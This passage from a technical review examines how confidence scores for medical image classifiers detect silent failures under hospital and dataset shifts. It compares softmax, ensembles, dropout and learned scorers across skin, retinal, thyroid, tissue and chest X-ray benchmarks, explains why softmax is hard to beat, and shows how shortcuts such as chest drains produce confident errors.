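Some results reverse from one type of change to another, which the averages don't show. DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch beat every other score when the New York clinic was the unseen site, but did poorly when the unseen site was Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse at every strength of darkening and better at every strength of brightening. On lung CT, the Deep Gamblers reserve averaged over dropout passes was the best score for changed brightness and for spiky nodules, but it was the worst for noise and fell behind on nodules with a low texture rating.

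Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since there were only three training runs, but the chest X-ray pattern held at all strengths and is less likely to be. The reversals make a successful test at one outside hospital weak evidence about the next one. Bungert and colleagues suspect that greater reliability on one kind of image makes a system more vulnerable on another.

### Where the silent failures lie

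Bungert and colleagues built a tool called SF-Visuals to find out why the scores fail. It maps a classifier's internal features by compressing those of each image to 50 numbers and then to a position in three dimensions, so images with similar features usually end up close together. Users can colour the points by class, hospital or outcome and click on a point to see the image. The tool also groups the points of each class or hospital into nine clusters and shows the most central image in each cluster. It lists the wrong predictions with the highest confidence as well.

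In the map for the New York clinic, some malignant lesions deep inside the benign cluster caused silent failures. These lesions are smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. Most silent failures lie along the border between the classes. Next to them is a layer of errors that the score detected, then a layer of false alarms, where the prediction was right but confidence was low. The score was ConfidNet, so another score might produce a different pattern.

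The unseen lesion types show a similar problem in the opposite direction. The benign lesions have rough skin and irregular shapes, which the classifier had learned to associate with malignancy. It may assign high confidence to the wrong class because these images can resemble typical examples of that class.

Other examples suggest different causes. One familiar dermoscopy image that was misclassified with high confidence lies so deep in the benign cluster that Bungert and colleagues suspect a wrong label or a rare lesion type with too few training images. For an image from a new clinic, the softmax baseline and Deep Gamblers made the same wrong prediction, but the baseline's confidence was low and Deep Gamblers' was high. These are selected examples, and the paper does not report how many failures have each cause.

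### Tissue slides from other hospitals

Jaeger and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2022, mostly on everyday photographs. Its medical data, the CAMELYON-17 lymph-node images, come from several hospitals. They tested a small convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The table gives the AURC in percent.

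| Network and score | Same hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax baseline | 1.01 | 14.3 |
| Convolutional, softmax averaged over dropout passes | 0.69 | 15.1 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 0.50 | 13.2 |
| Convolutional, Deep Gamblers reserve | 0.41 | 21.8 |
| Convolutional, DeVries and Taylor | 3.38 | 28.2 |
| Transformer, softmax baseline | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| Transformer, softmax averaged over dropout passes | 0.01 | 30.4 |
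| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | 9.5 |

Among the table's scores computed with a convolutional network, the reserve has the best in-domain result but one of the worst at other hospitals. ConfidNet beats the baseline in both settings, but its AURC was almost twice the baseline's on the new microscopy batches in the later benchmark. Replacing the convolutional network with the transformer more than halved the baseline's AURC at other hospitals, a much larger improvement than changing the score gave.

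Dropout does not always improve results. When the transformer is tested at other hospitals, its AURC with dropout is almost five times its AURC with the single-pass softmax score. The AURC alone does not distinguish worse predictions from a worse ranking of them. Results on this dataset also varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs for the convolutional network instead of their usual five.

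*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests credal ensembles, which express uncertainty as a set of possible probabilities instead of a single average, on the same kind of slides. The test images came from clinics and scanners absent from training. The paper's own method did best. Another credal ensemble method became less accurate as it rejected more of the images it rated uncertain, so it was rejecting the wrong cases. Both methods ranked images by epistemic uncertainty, which should reflect gaps in what the model has learned and is in theory the right signal for an unfamiliar hospital.

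### Retinal photographs from another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) included deep ensembles in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 American retinal photographs from EyePACS to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, then tested the networks on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, an Indian collection with different cameras and patients and noisier images. Each ensemble had three members, and every result is an average over six random seeds.

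All the methods ranked images by the entropy of the average prediction. For a single network and two classes, this ranking is the same as the softmax baseline's. Mean-field variational inference, also in the table, learns a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight. The figures are accuracy percentages, first on all images and then on the half with the lowest entropy.

| Method | US, all images | US, half referred | India, all images | India, half referred |
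|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 |

On the Indian images, using the single network's confidence to refer half the patients was only slightly better than referring half at random. It would leave about 62 silent failures per 1,000 patients, compared with 69 with random referral. The deep ensemble would leave about 38, the clearest case in these benchmarks of an ensemble beating a single network's softmax score under shift. The ensemble's advantage before referral was only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the gain came from better ranking of cases by confidence.

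*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* offers a plausible mechanism. Averaging several models moves probabilities away from 0 and 1 and weakens confident errors that only one member makes, but it cannot help when all members make the same error. When the system kept only the most certain 30% of the Indian images, the deep ensemble's accuracy fell again, to 90.1%, so some of its most confident predictions were wrong. The single network's accuracy in that group was 85.4%, lower than its accuracy on all images.

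Here too, in-domain results would have predicted performance on the new images poorly. Monte Carlo dropout was the best single-model method on the American images but hardly better than the plain network on the Indian ones. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on the Indian images, despite being among the weakest on the American ones.

Band and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the classifier's AUC for diagnosis. On all the Indian images, the single network's AUC was 92.2%, higher than the 87.4% on the American images, so an ordinary validation study would have suggested that the classifier worked well in India. On the 30% of Indian images where the network was most certain, its AUC fell to 55.4%, close to guessing, although its accuracy was 85.4%. Both figures can be true if nearly all the accepted predictions are the same. For example, if a system accepts 1,000 images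 and calls them all healthy, but 150 show disease, it is right 85% of the time, yet its probabilities may not separate the 150 from the rest at all. The classifier's AUC on accepted images therefore depends on which images remain, and it should not replace a direct count of silent failures.

Band and colleagues also tested a change in disease severity. They trained networks on eyes with no, mild or moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 images of severe or proliferative disease. Referral worked well in this test. Monte Carlo dropout classified every remaining image correctly after referring about half of the set, while the single network had to refer nearly 70% to do the same. Several other methods did worse than the single network, and some missed severe disease with high confidence.

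This outcome is very different from the failure on unseen skin lesions, although both tests involve a form of disease absent from training. Severe retinopathy often looks like a stronger version of moderate retinopathy, so the features the network has learned usually lead it to the right class. The unseen benign skin lesions, however, looked like malignant ones. Which class a disease variant resembles may therefore matter more than how far it differs from the training images.

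### Thyroid nodules and a fixed referral rule

A benchmark can average over all thresholds, but a hospital would receive a system with its thresholds already set. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested such a system, built from five networks trained on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 ultrasound images. The system first refers images on which the networks disagree, as measured by mutual information. For the remaining images, it recommends a biopsy if the average probability of cancer is high, recommends no biopsy if it is low, and refers any image in between.

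On images from TN5000, disagreement was the worst of three ways to rank errors, with an AURC of 4.5%, compared with 3.6% for the variance of the five probabilities and 3.1% for the softmax probability of the ensemble's average. Sadib and colleagues kept disagreement as their main score because it was the subject of their study. Using five networks instead of one lowered the softmax score's AURC from 3.24% to 3.10%, a small but statistically clear gain.

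When the system was applied unchanged to 614 images from another collection, TN3K, its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from about 89% to 67%. The table compares the same policy on both collections.

| Outcome | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60% | 36% |
| No biopsy recommended | 9% | 1% |
| Cancer among nodules recommended for biopsy | 95% | 62% |

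The system referred twice as many images when they were unfamiliar, but 83 of the 227 it did not refer were benign nodules that it recommended for biopsy. This is an error rate of 37%, compared with 33% for the classifier without any referral. The error rate was higher among the accepted cases because nearly all were predictions of cancer, which were less reliable than benign predictions on TN3K. A stricter version of the policy referred 84% of the images, and 22 of its 94 biopsy recommendations were still for benign nodules.

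Part of the fall from 95% to 62% occurs because cancer makes up 71% of TN5000 but only 38% of TN3K, and a rarer disease means more false alarms for each true alarm. If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules exactly as it did on TN5000, this change alone would have lowered the figure to about 83%. The remaining 20 or so points must come from other differences between the two collections, including how the researchers cropped the nodules. Sadib and colleagues report the TN3K policy results only for disagreement, so it is unknown whether the softmax score would have transferred better.

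### More errors, even when the ranking holds up

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) makes it possible to separate accuracy from ranking. The researchers trained three networks of different designs to recognise nine conditions in retinal photographs from Bangladesh, then tested them on two outside collections, RFMiD and JSIEC, using the seven conditions that each collection shares with the training data. They used the softmax probability as the confidence score throughout.

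The table compares one network (DenseNet-169), the average of all three networks, and that average combined with a specialist network. The specialist network analyses the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and helps to separate glaucoma, short-sightedness and healthy eyes. The last column gives AUGRC, an average over all levels of coverage, calculated from the reported accuracy and failure AUROC.

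| Test images | System | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Silent failures per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | One network | 89.9% | 0.832 | 20 |
| Bangladesh | Average of three | 90.9% | 0.874 | 15 |
| Bangladesh | Average plus specialist | 91.0% | 0.864 | 15 |
| RFMiD | One network | 63.3% | 0.876 | 96 |
| RFMiD | Average of three | 68.3% | 0.834 | 86 |
| RFMiD | Average plus specialist | 80.9% | 0.820 | 46 |
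| JSIEC | One network | 79.6% | 0.760 | 60 |
| JSIEC | Average of three | 81.5% | 0.754 | 54 |
| JSIEC | Average plus specialist | 83.8% | 0.783 | 43 |

On RFMiD, the single network's confidence scores separated correct from incorrect predictions better than they had on familiar images, but its silent failures rose almost fivefold because it made many more errors. Failure AUROC alone would not have shown this increase. The system with the specialist had the lowest failure AUROC of the three on RFMiD but by far the fewest silent failures. At a new hospital, improving the classifier can therefore reduce silent failures more than improving the confidence score.

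The size of the specialist's benefit is uncertain. These figures come from one training run, in which the specialist raised accuracy on RFMiD by 12.5 percentage points. The average gain over three runs was 4.9 points, and accuracy fell in one run. Sourav and colleagues had also seen results on both outside collections while designing the specialist, and the JSIEC test includes only 260 images.

They also fixed a confidence threshold for the three-network average, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted predictions. On new images from Bangladesh, the system accepted 88% of cases and was right on 94.7% of them. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs in JSIEC and RFMiD, as it should, but accuracy fell much further. The system accepted 67% of JSIEC cases and was right on 85.0% of them, and it accepted 59% of RFMiD cases and was right on 66.5% of them.

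Sourav and colleagues tried to improve the probabilities with label-shift correction. This method uses unlabelled images to estimate how common each disease is in the new collection, then raises the probabilities of diseases that have become more common and lowers the others. On JSIEC, it lowered excess AURC for all eight systems tested. On RFMiD, it raised excess AURC for six of the eight, nearly doubling it for one network. A likely reason is that the correction assumes each disease looks the same in both collections. If a new camera makes healthy eyes look diseased, the method can overestimate the disease rate and reinforce the classifier's errors.

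### Unusual images and wrong predictions

One response to these results is to use out-of-distribution detection to find unfamiliar images and refer them all. Many developers of these methods say their goal is to catch classifier errors. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual tests score a method on how well it separates images outside the training distribution from familiar ones, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right.

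A detector can recognise X-rays from a new hospital perfectly and still be poor at identifying the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays from its original hospital and 200 errors on 1,000 from a new hospital. A detector that perfectly distinguishes the two hospitals would score 100% on the usual test for detecting a change of hospital. If the system referred every X-ray from the new hospital to a radiologist, it would catch 200 errors, miss the other 100 and refer 800 correct predictions. Used as a confidence score, the detector's output would have a failure AUROC of only 0.60.

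*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical benchmark for detecting unusual images, and tests 24 methods on 14 datasets. The team trained one classifier to recognize dividing cells in tissue, one for surgical instruments in gallbladder operations and one for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. Some of the unusual images come from the same task but a different scanner, some show related material such as other cancers or brains with strokes, and some are unrelated, such as heart scans.

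For related but unfamiliar images, the softmax baseline and Monte Carlo dropout both had an average AUROC of 53%, barely better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance reached 79%. A version that uses features from all levels of the network reached 96%, but it learned how to weight these levels from examples of unusual images.

In one case, softmax confidence was higher on the unfamiliar images. The instrument classifier gave its "grasper" predictions an average probability of 79% on familiar operations and 94% on robotic operations on pigs, which use different instruments. The network's features for these new instruments were mostly close to those for graspers, so it confidently classified them as graspers.

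These results are compatible with the softmax baseline's good record at detecting errors. In the instrument benchmark, some of the "unusual" images show moderate smoke, often in parts of the picture without an instrument. The classifier may still recognise the instrument in such an image. A failure detector would then be right to accept the prediction, but the benchmark would count the image as missed. The best method separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse when only the type of cell was new, which suggests that it mainly detects differences in how the images were made.

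The two tasks coincide when an image belongs to none of the classes, because every possible prediction is then wrong. This would happen if a heart scan were sent to an Alzheimer's classifier by mistake, and a distance-based check would be a sensible safeguard. In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, scores designed for unusual images did best on pictures from unrelated classes, but softmax scores mostly did better when the classes stayed the same and the images changed, as with the lymph-node tissue from other hospitals.

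## Why the softmax score is hard to beat

Purpose-built scores beat the softmax baseline in many individual comparisons, but none beats it reliably. This is partly because ranking by the largest probability is the best possible method when the probabilities are right. Many alternatives also repeat information that softmax already uses, and some errors come from images that even experts cannot classify with certainty. Flaws in study design have probably made some new scores look better than they are.

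### The best ranking when the probabilities are right

Suppose a system has to accept 80% of its X-rays. It accepts image A, where the prediction has a 30% chance of being wrong, and refers image B, where the chance is 10%. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of silent failures by 0.2. A swap like this helps whenever a referred image is less risky than an accepted one, so the best system accepts the images with the lowest chance of error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves this for any fixed classifier. It also proves that the same kind of rule is best for a hospital that sets a maximum error rate and wants to accept as many images as possible.

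If the network's probabilities are exactly right, the chance of error is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, so no score can be expected to rank images better than softmax. The argument goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 weighed the harm of an error against that of a referral. If a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as a referral, Chow's rule refers every image with a top probability below 0.80.

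The probabilities do not have to be exact. Franc and colleagues show that a score only has to put the images in the right order, so an overconfident network can make the same decisions as one with accurate probabilities if the hospital raises its threshold. A single threshold requires even less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a threshold of 0.80 only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.80, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

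However, failure detection depends on ranking individual images correctly by risk, which calibration does not guarantee. A calibrated network can give the same confidence to safer and riskier images. A second score can then help separate them, as the spread of dropout predictions apparently did for Hauke and colleagues. A network that relies on a shortcut can also be well calibrated overall and still give high confidence to wrong predictions for one group of patients.

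Nobody has proved that real networks come close to the right order. Cross-entropy averaged over all patients is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, so training pushes the network towards those probabilities. But a large network can also lower the loss on its training images by memorising them. The proof therefore makes softmax a sensible default, but it doesn't show that softmax is the best score for any actual classifier.

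Learned scorers also have some theoretical support. Franc and colleagues prove that two ways of training a scorer would find the right order with unlimited examples. One trains the scorer to predict whether the classifier is wrong, and the other minimises a quantity almost identical to AUGRC. In their experiments, the second method consistently beat common baselines. But a scorer for medical images may have only a few dozen errors to learn from, so the guarantee is of little practical help.

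### Stability checks mostly repeat the margin

Some scores test whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. If rotating an X-ray by two degrees changes the prediction from pneumonia to no pneumonia, the original prediction looks unreliable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) explains why such checks add little to the softmax score.

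Their argument uses the logits, the network's raw outputs. The margin is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. The changed image produces new logits, and the displacement is the straight-line distance between the old logits and the new ones. Kalita and Singh prove that the predicted class can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × displacement

The prediction can change only if another logit reaches the largest one. A displacement of a given length reduces the margin between the two most when it lowers the largest logit and raises the other by the same amount. The margin then shrinks by √2 times the length of the displacement. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the margin is 3, so the displacement must have a length of at least 3/√2, or about 2.1. Lowering the first logit by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 makes them equal.

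The original output already contains the margin, so a stability check can add information only through the displacement. The displacement would help if wrong predictions moved further than right ones with the same logits. The proof does not establish whether they do, so Kalita and Singh tested this. In each of 84 runs, they sorted the images into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong predictions within each group. The displacement separated them with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

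The full study has 201 evaluations on three sets of everyday photographs and one medical dataset, OCTMNIST, which contains 28 × 28 pixel retinal scans. Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that leave the prediction the same with the average change in confidence. The table gives the score's failure AUROC on unaltered test images. In the "frozen" networks, only the final layer was trained for the task.

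| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax baseline | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, frozen | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 worse (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. It did no better at detecting confident errors. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.90, the share of changes that left the prediction intact had a failure AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

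On the retinal scans, the consistency score reached 0.693 and softmax 0.778. Some wrong predictions on these scans were stable. Drusen, deposits under the retina, appear in 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One frozen network correctly classified only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others. Because the class frequencies differ, the study's only medical test is not strictly in-domain.

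Stability did help when noise made the softmax score unreliable. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in failure AUROC. Blurring was the most useful check. On its own, it reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it can reverse predictions that the noise caused.

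But the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin on images that were already blurred, so a hospital would need to know which kind of corruption it was dealing with. Kalita and Singh also combined confidence and consistency in a score trained on other kinds of corruption, but adding consistency improved its result on noise by only 0.002.

Averaging confidence over altered copies of an image worked better than counting changed predictions. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave a failure AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax. For the thirteen mixed designs, it only matched softmax. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the probability estimate itself, while agreement between predictions is a noisier version of the same information. The small gains from averaging dropout passes in Bungert and colleagues'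 benchmark fit this explanation, but neither study tests it directly.

### Ambiguous images and disputed labels

Averaging predictions cannot remove uncertainty that comes from the image or its label. Suppose each expert who looks at a skin lesion has a 60% chance of calling it malignant. The best prediction is "malignant", but if the dataset uses the majority vote of three such experts, the label will be "benign" about 35% of the time, and the benchmark will count the prediction as a failure. Averaging a thousand dropout passes could at most estimate these odds more precisely.

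*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) expresses this limit for two classes. If *η* is the true probability of disease given the image, even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability

1 − max(*η*, 1 − *η*)

A better confidence score can identify more of the ambiguous images for referral, but it cannot predict which of them the classifier will get wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are clear, with a 2% chance of error, and 200 are ambiguous, with a 40% chance. The classifier will make about 16 errors on the clear images and 80 on the ambiguous ones. As in the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, even a score based on each image's exact chance of error would fall well short of a failure AUROC of 1. In this example, it would reach about 0.85.

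Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a confident prediction counted as an error may be correct. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or mislabelled photographs among the most confident errors on CIFAR-10, both with dropout entropy and with the Deep Gamblers reserve. The dropout network's predictions for these photographs stayed confident over repeated passes, which was reasonable where the label was wrong. These are a few everyday photographs, so they do not show how common such errors are in medicine.

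Medical labels can be at least as doubtful. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which observers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In their own experiments, they kept such disagreement in the labels, so an image that six of ten experts call positive counts as 60% positive instead of fully positive.

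In a study by Lionetti and colleagues, the choice of labels often affected which of four networks performed best on chest X-rays and skin lesions. On one X-ray collection, an older design called VGG-16 was best for collapsed lungs, scarred lungs and thickening of the lung lining. The study compared classifiers, not confidence scores, so the effect on failure detection is conjecture. But the choice of labels could also reverse the ranking of two confidence scores whose benchmark results differ by 0.01 or 0.02.

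The medical benchmarks do not measure how many of the classifiers' errors come from ambiguity or bad labels. Measuring this would require several independent readings of each image, which few public datasets include. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because Bungert and colleagues found many confident errors near the border between benign and malignant lesions, where a better confidence score should have been lower.

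### Comparisons that favour the new score

A new score can look good because the baseline is weak. For example, a study might train only its baseline with label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with a lower value, such as 90%, and spreads the rest over all the classes. Label smoothing may improve accuracy, but *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (2024) finds that it makes a network worse at deciding which predictions to reject. The new score could then win for a reason unrelated to its design.

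Special training can also improve a network even when the confidence score it adds is worse than softmax. SelectiveNet trains an additional output to decide which predictions to accept. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that methods of this kind work better when the same network's softmax probability replaces the learned output. With that replacement, any advantage over an ordinary network comes from the training. The paper's own method is a partial exception, since on ImageNet its learned output did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did with softmax.

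AURC and AUGRC can hide this difference because they also depend on the classifier's accuracy, so a study also has to compare confidence scores on the same predictions or report failure AUROC separately.

A developer who tunes a confidence score on few errors can easily mistake luck for progress. With about 40 errors, as in the breast ultrasound test set, a failure AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the developer tried ten equally good versions of a score and their results varied independently, the best would look about 0.07 better than it was. Results on the same images tend to vary together, so the effect is smaller, but it could still produce an apparent gain of 0.02.

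Setting aside more data for the scorer can weaken the classifier. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) notes this problem with two methods that reserve half of the training data for learning where the classifier makes mistakes. The results also depend on how the data happen to be split.

A small experiment can also make a new score look bad. *ShiftGuard* (November 2026) combined softmax and entropy with the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The author, Mitra Varun Gogulapati, fitted the weights on 1,000 images, 76 of which the classifier got wrong. On 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, adding the distance lowered the failure AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, 34 were wrong, compared with 8 with entropy alone.

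Seventy-six errors should be enough to set three weights, so having few errors probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting procedure optimized the accuracy of the error probabilities rather than the ranking of predictions, which let noise in the distances reorder the most confident ones. He did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one training run.

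### A small gain from the network's features

To show a real improvement, a new score has to beat a well-trained softmax baseline on the same network's predictions, with all settings chosen before anyone looks at the test results. A score that needs ten passes per image should also beat softmax averaged over ten passes. The gain should appear on several datasets with enough errors to measure it.

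*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) comes close to meeting these requirements on everyday photographs. One of its networks represents each image with 768 feature values, which softmax reduces to a single confidence. For any one image, small changes to the features in 767 of 768 independent directions hardly affect that confidence. The paper's method, CANARY, looks for useful feature information that the softmax confidence does not capture.

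CANARY first removes the directions in which the features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes. It then compares the remainder with correctly classified training images of the predicted class, using the distance to the 100th nearest one. It converts this distance and the softmax probability into percentiles, *s*₁ for softmax and *s*₂ for the distance, and combines them:

score = *w* ln *s*₁ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*₂

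Shin and Kim chose the weight *w* using unaltered validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax always counted for most of the score. The table shows average results on corrupted photographs, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. The last column shows the reduction in AUGRC, in silent failures per 1,000 images.

| Network | Softmax, failure AUROC | CANARY, failure AUROC | Silent failures avoided per 1,000 |
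|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 2.0 |

Across five networks, CANARY matched or improved the excess AURC of softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons. However, 375 of these comparisons use artificial corruptions of the same photographs, so they provide less evidence than independent comparisons would. The gains are consistent but small, and largest where softmax is weakest. For two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the average AUROC gain was 0.0042 for the version with the weaker softmax score and 0.0008 for the other.

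The study also supports the redundancy explanation. When Shin and Kim used feature distances alone, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distances with softmax, the gain fell to about 0.2 points. Softmax apparently already contains most of the class information in these distances, which may be why the simpler distance in *ShiftGuard* did not help.

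Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work. Rare diseases could be a problem, because CANARY needs at least 100 correctly classified training images per class. CANARY also cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class.

### When new images do not follow the training distribution

The optimality of softmax depends on one further condition, that the test images follow the same distribution as the training images. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. It refers an image *x* when

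*a* · (1 − max *p*ₖ) + *b* · *P*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)/*P*ᵢₙ(*x*) > *c*

Here *p*ₖ is the true probability of class *k* under the training distribution, and the ratio compares the image's likelihood among unfamiliar images with its likelihood among familiar ones. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the costs of different mistakes, the mix of images and the share that clinicians can review. The rule reduces to Chow's if there are no unfamiliar images. Otherwise, referring an image may be best even if its softmax probability is close to 1, because that probability contains no information about the ratio.

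This can go badly wrong when patients have a disease that was absent from the training data. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish moles from melanomas, but the clinic also sees a third type of lesion. The table gives the true probabilities for two images.

| | Mole | Melanoma | Unseen type | Softmax probability of "mole" | Chance that "mole" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 55% |
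| Image B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 40% |

Softmax divides all the probability between the two known classes, so image A gets a score of 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 even if training was perfect. This score ranks A as much safer than B, although the prediction for A is more likely to be wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, no softmax threshold reproduces the best decisions. The maximum logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about the unfamiliar images.

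## Confident errors from shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A network can also make confident errors even when its training data included every disease in the clinic. If it has learned to identify a disease by a shortcut feature that most patients with the disease share, it tends to misclassify the patients who lack that feature. These errors can be among its most confident predictions.

### How a shortcut makes an error confident

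*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that some of the correlations behind shortcuts come from biased data collection, while others exist in the world. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so collecting more X-rays would not remove the correlation between the two.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 patients already have a drain. Of the other 900 patients, 10 have a drain for a different reason. A network trained on images with the same proportions has learned only to recognise drains. The table shows its output.

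| Patients | Number | Probability of collapse | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 0.89 | Collapse (right) | 0.89 |
| No collapse, drain | 10 | 0.89 | Collapse (wrong) | 0.89 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 0.022 | No collapse (wrong) | 0.978 |
| No collapse, no drain | 890 | 0.022 | No collapse (right) | 0.978 |

The probabilities are the disease rates among patients with a drain (80 of 90) and without one (20 of 910). The network is perfectly calibrated and classifies 97% of the X-rays correctly, but it misses all 20 untreated patients with the disease and is more confident about them than about any patient with a drain.

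If the hospital refers the 90 least confident predictions, radiologists receive the 90 X-rays with drains. They correct 10 false alarms but see none of the 20 missed collapses. The error rate among accepted predictions still falls from 3.0% to 2.2%, so referral appears to work. The failure AUROC is about 0.63, better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only because of the false alarms. If the missed collapses were the only errors, it would be 0.46.

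Recalibration would not help, because the probabilities already match the disease rates. No system that uses only the presence of a drain could rank the cases better, and catching the missed collapses requires information about the lung itself.

Real networks usually combine a shortcut with genuine signs of disease. Suppose a visible lung edge is ten times as common in X-rays with a collapsed lung as in other X-rays, whether or not there is a drain. If a patient has a visible lung edge but no drain, the edge raises the odds of collapse from 20:890 to 200:890, a probability of 0.18. A network that weighed both features correctly would still miss the collapse, but its confidence would be 0.82 instead of 0.978, and a threshold of 0.85 would send the patient to a radiologist. So whether the shortcut causes a silent failure depends on how much weight the network gives to the lung edge.

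Several things lower that weight. Training rewards the right label regardless of how the network reaches it, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to rely on simpler or less noisy features. A drain is often easier to recognise than the faint edge of a partly collapsed lung. Large networks may also memorise the few training images that lack the shortcut, which would leave a learned scorer such as ConfidNet with few errors on untreated patients to learn from.

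### Drains and metal hardware

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered in 2019 that a network trained on NIH ChestX-ray14 was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in these patients. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

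These three figures are not quite consistent. If both groups had been compared with the same X-rays without a collapse, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.91. The comparisons probably used somewhat different images, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The same paper describes a similar pattern in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A network had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Unlike a drain, hardware can itself be a valid reason to call an X-ray abnormal. But easy cases like these raise the average and can hide poor results on the rest.

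In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the drain test with new networks and labels. They trained on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a large American collection, and tested on sets of 600 images, half of them with a collapsed lung. Only the share of collapsed lungs with a drain changed between tests. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis.

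| Collapsed lungs in the test set | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
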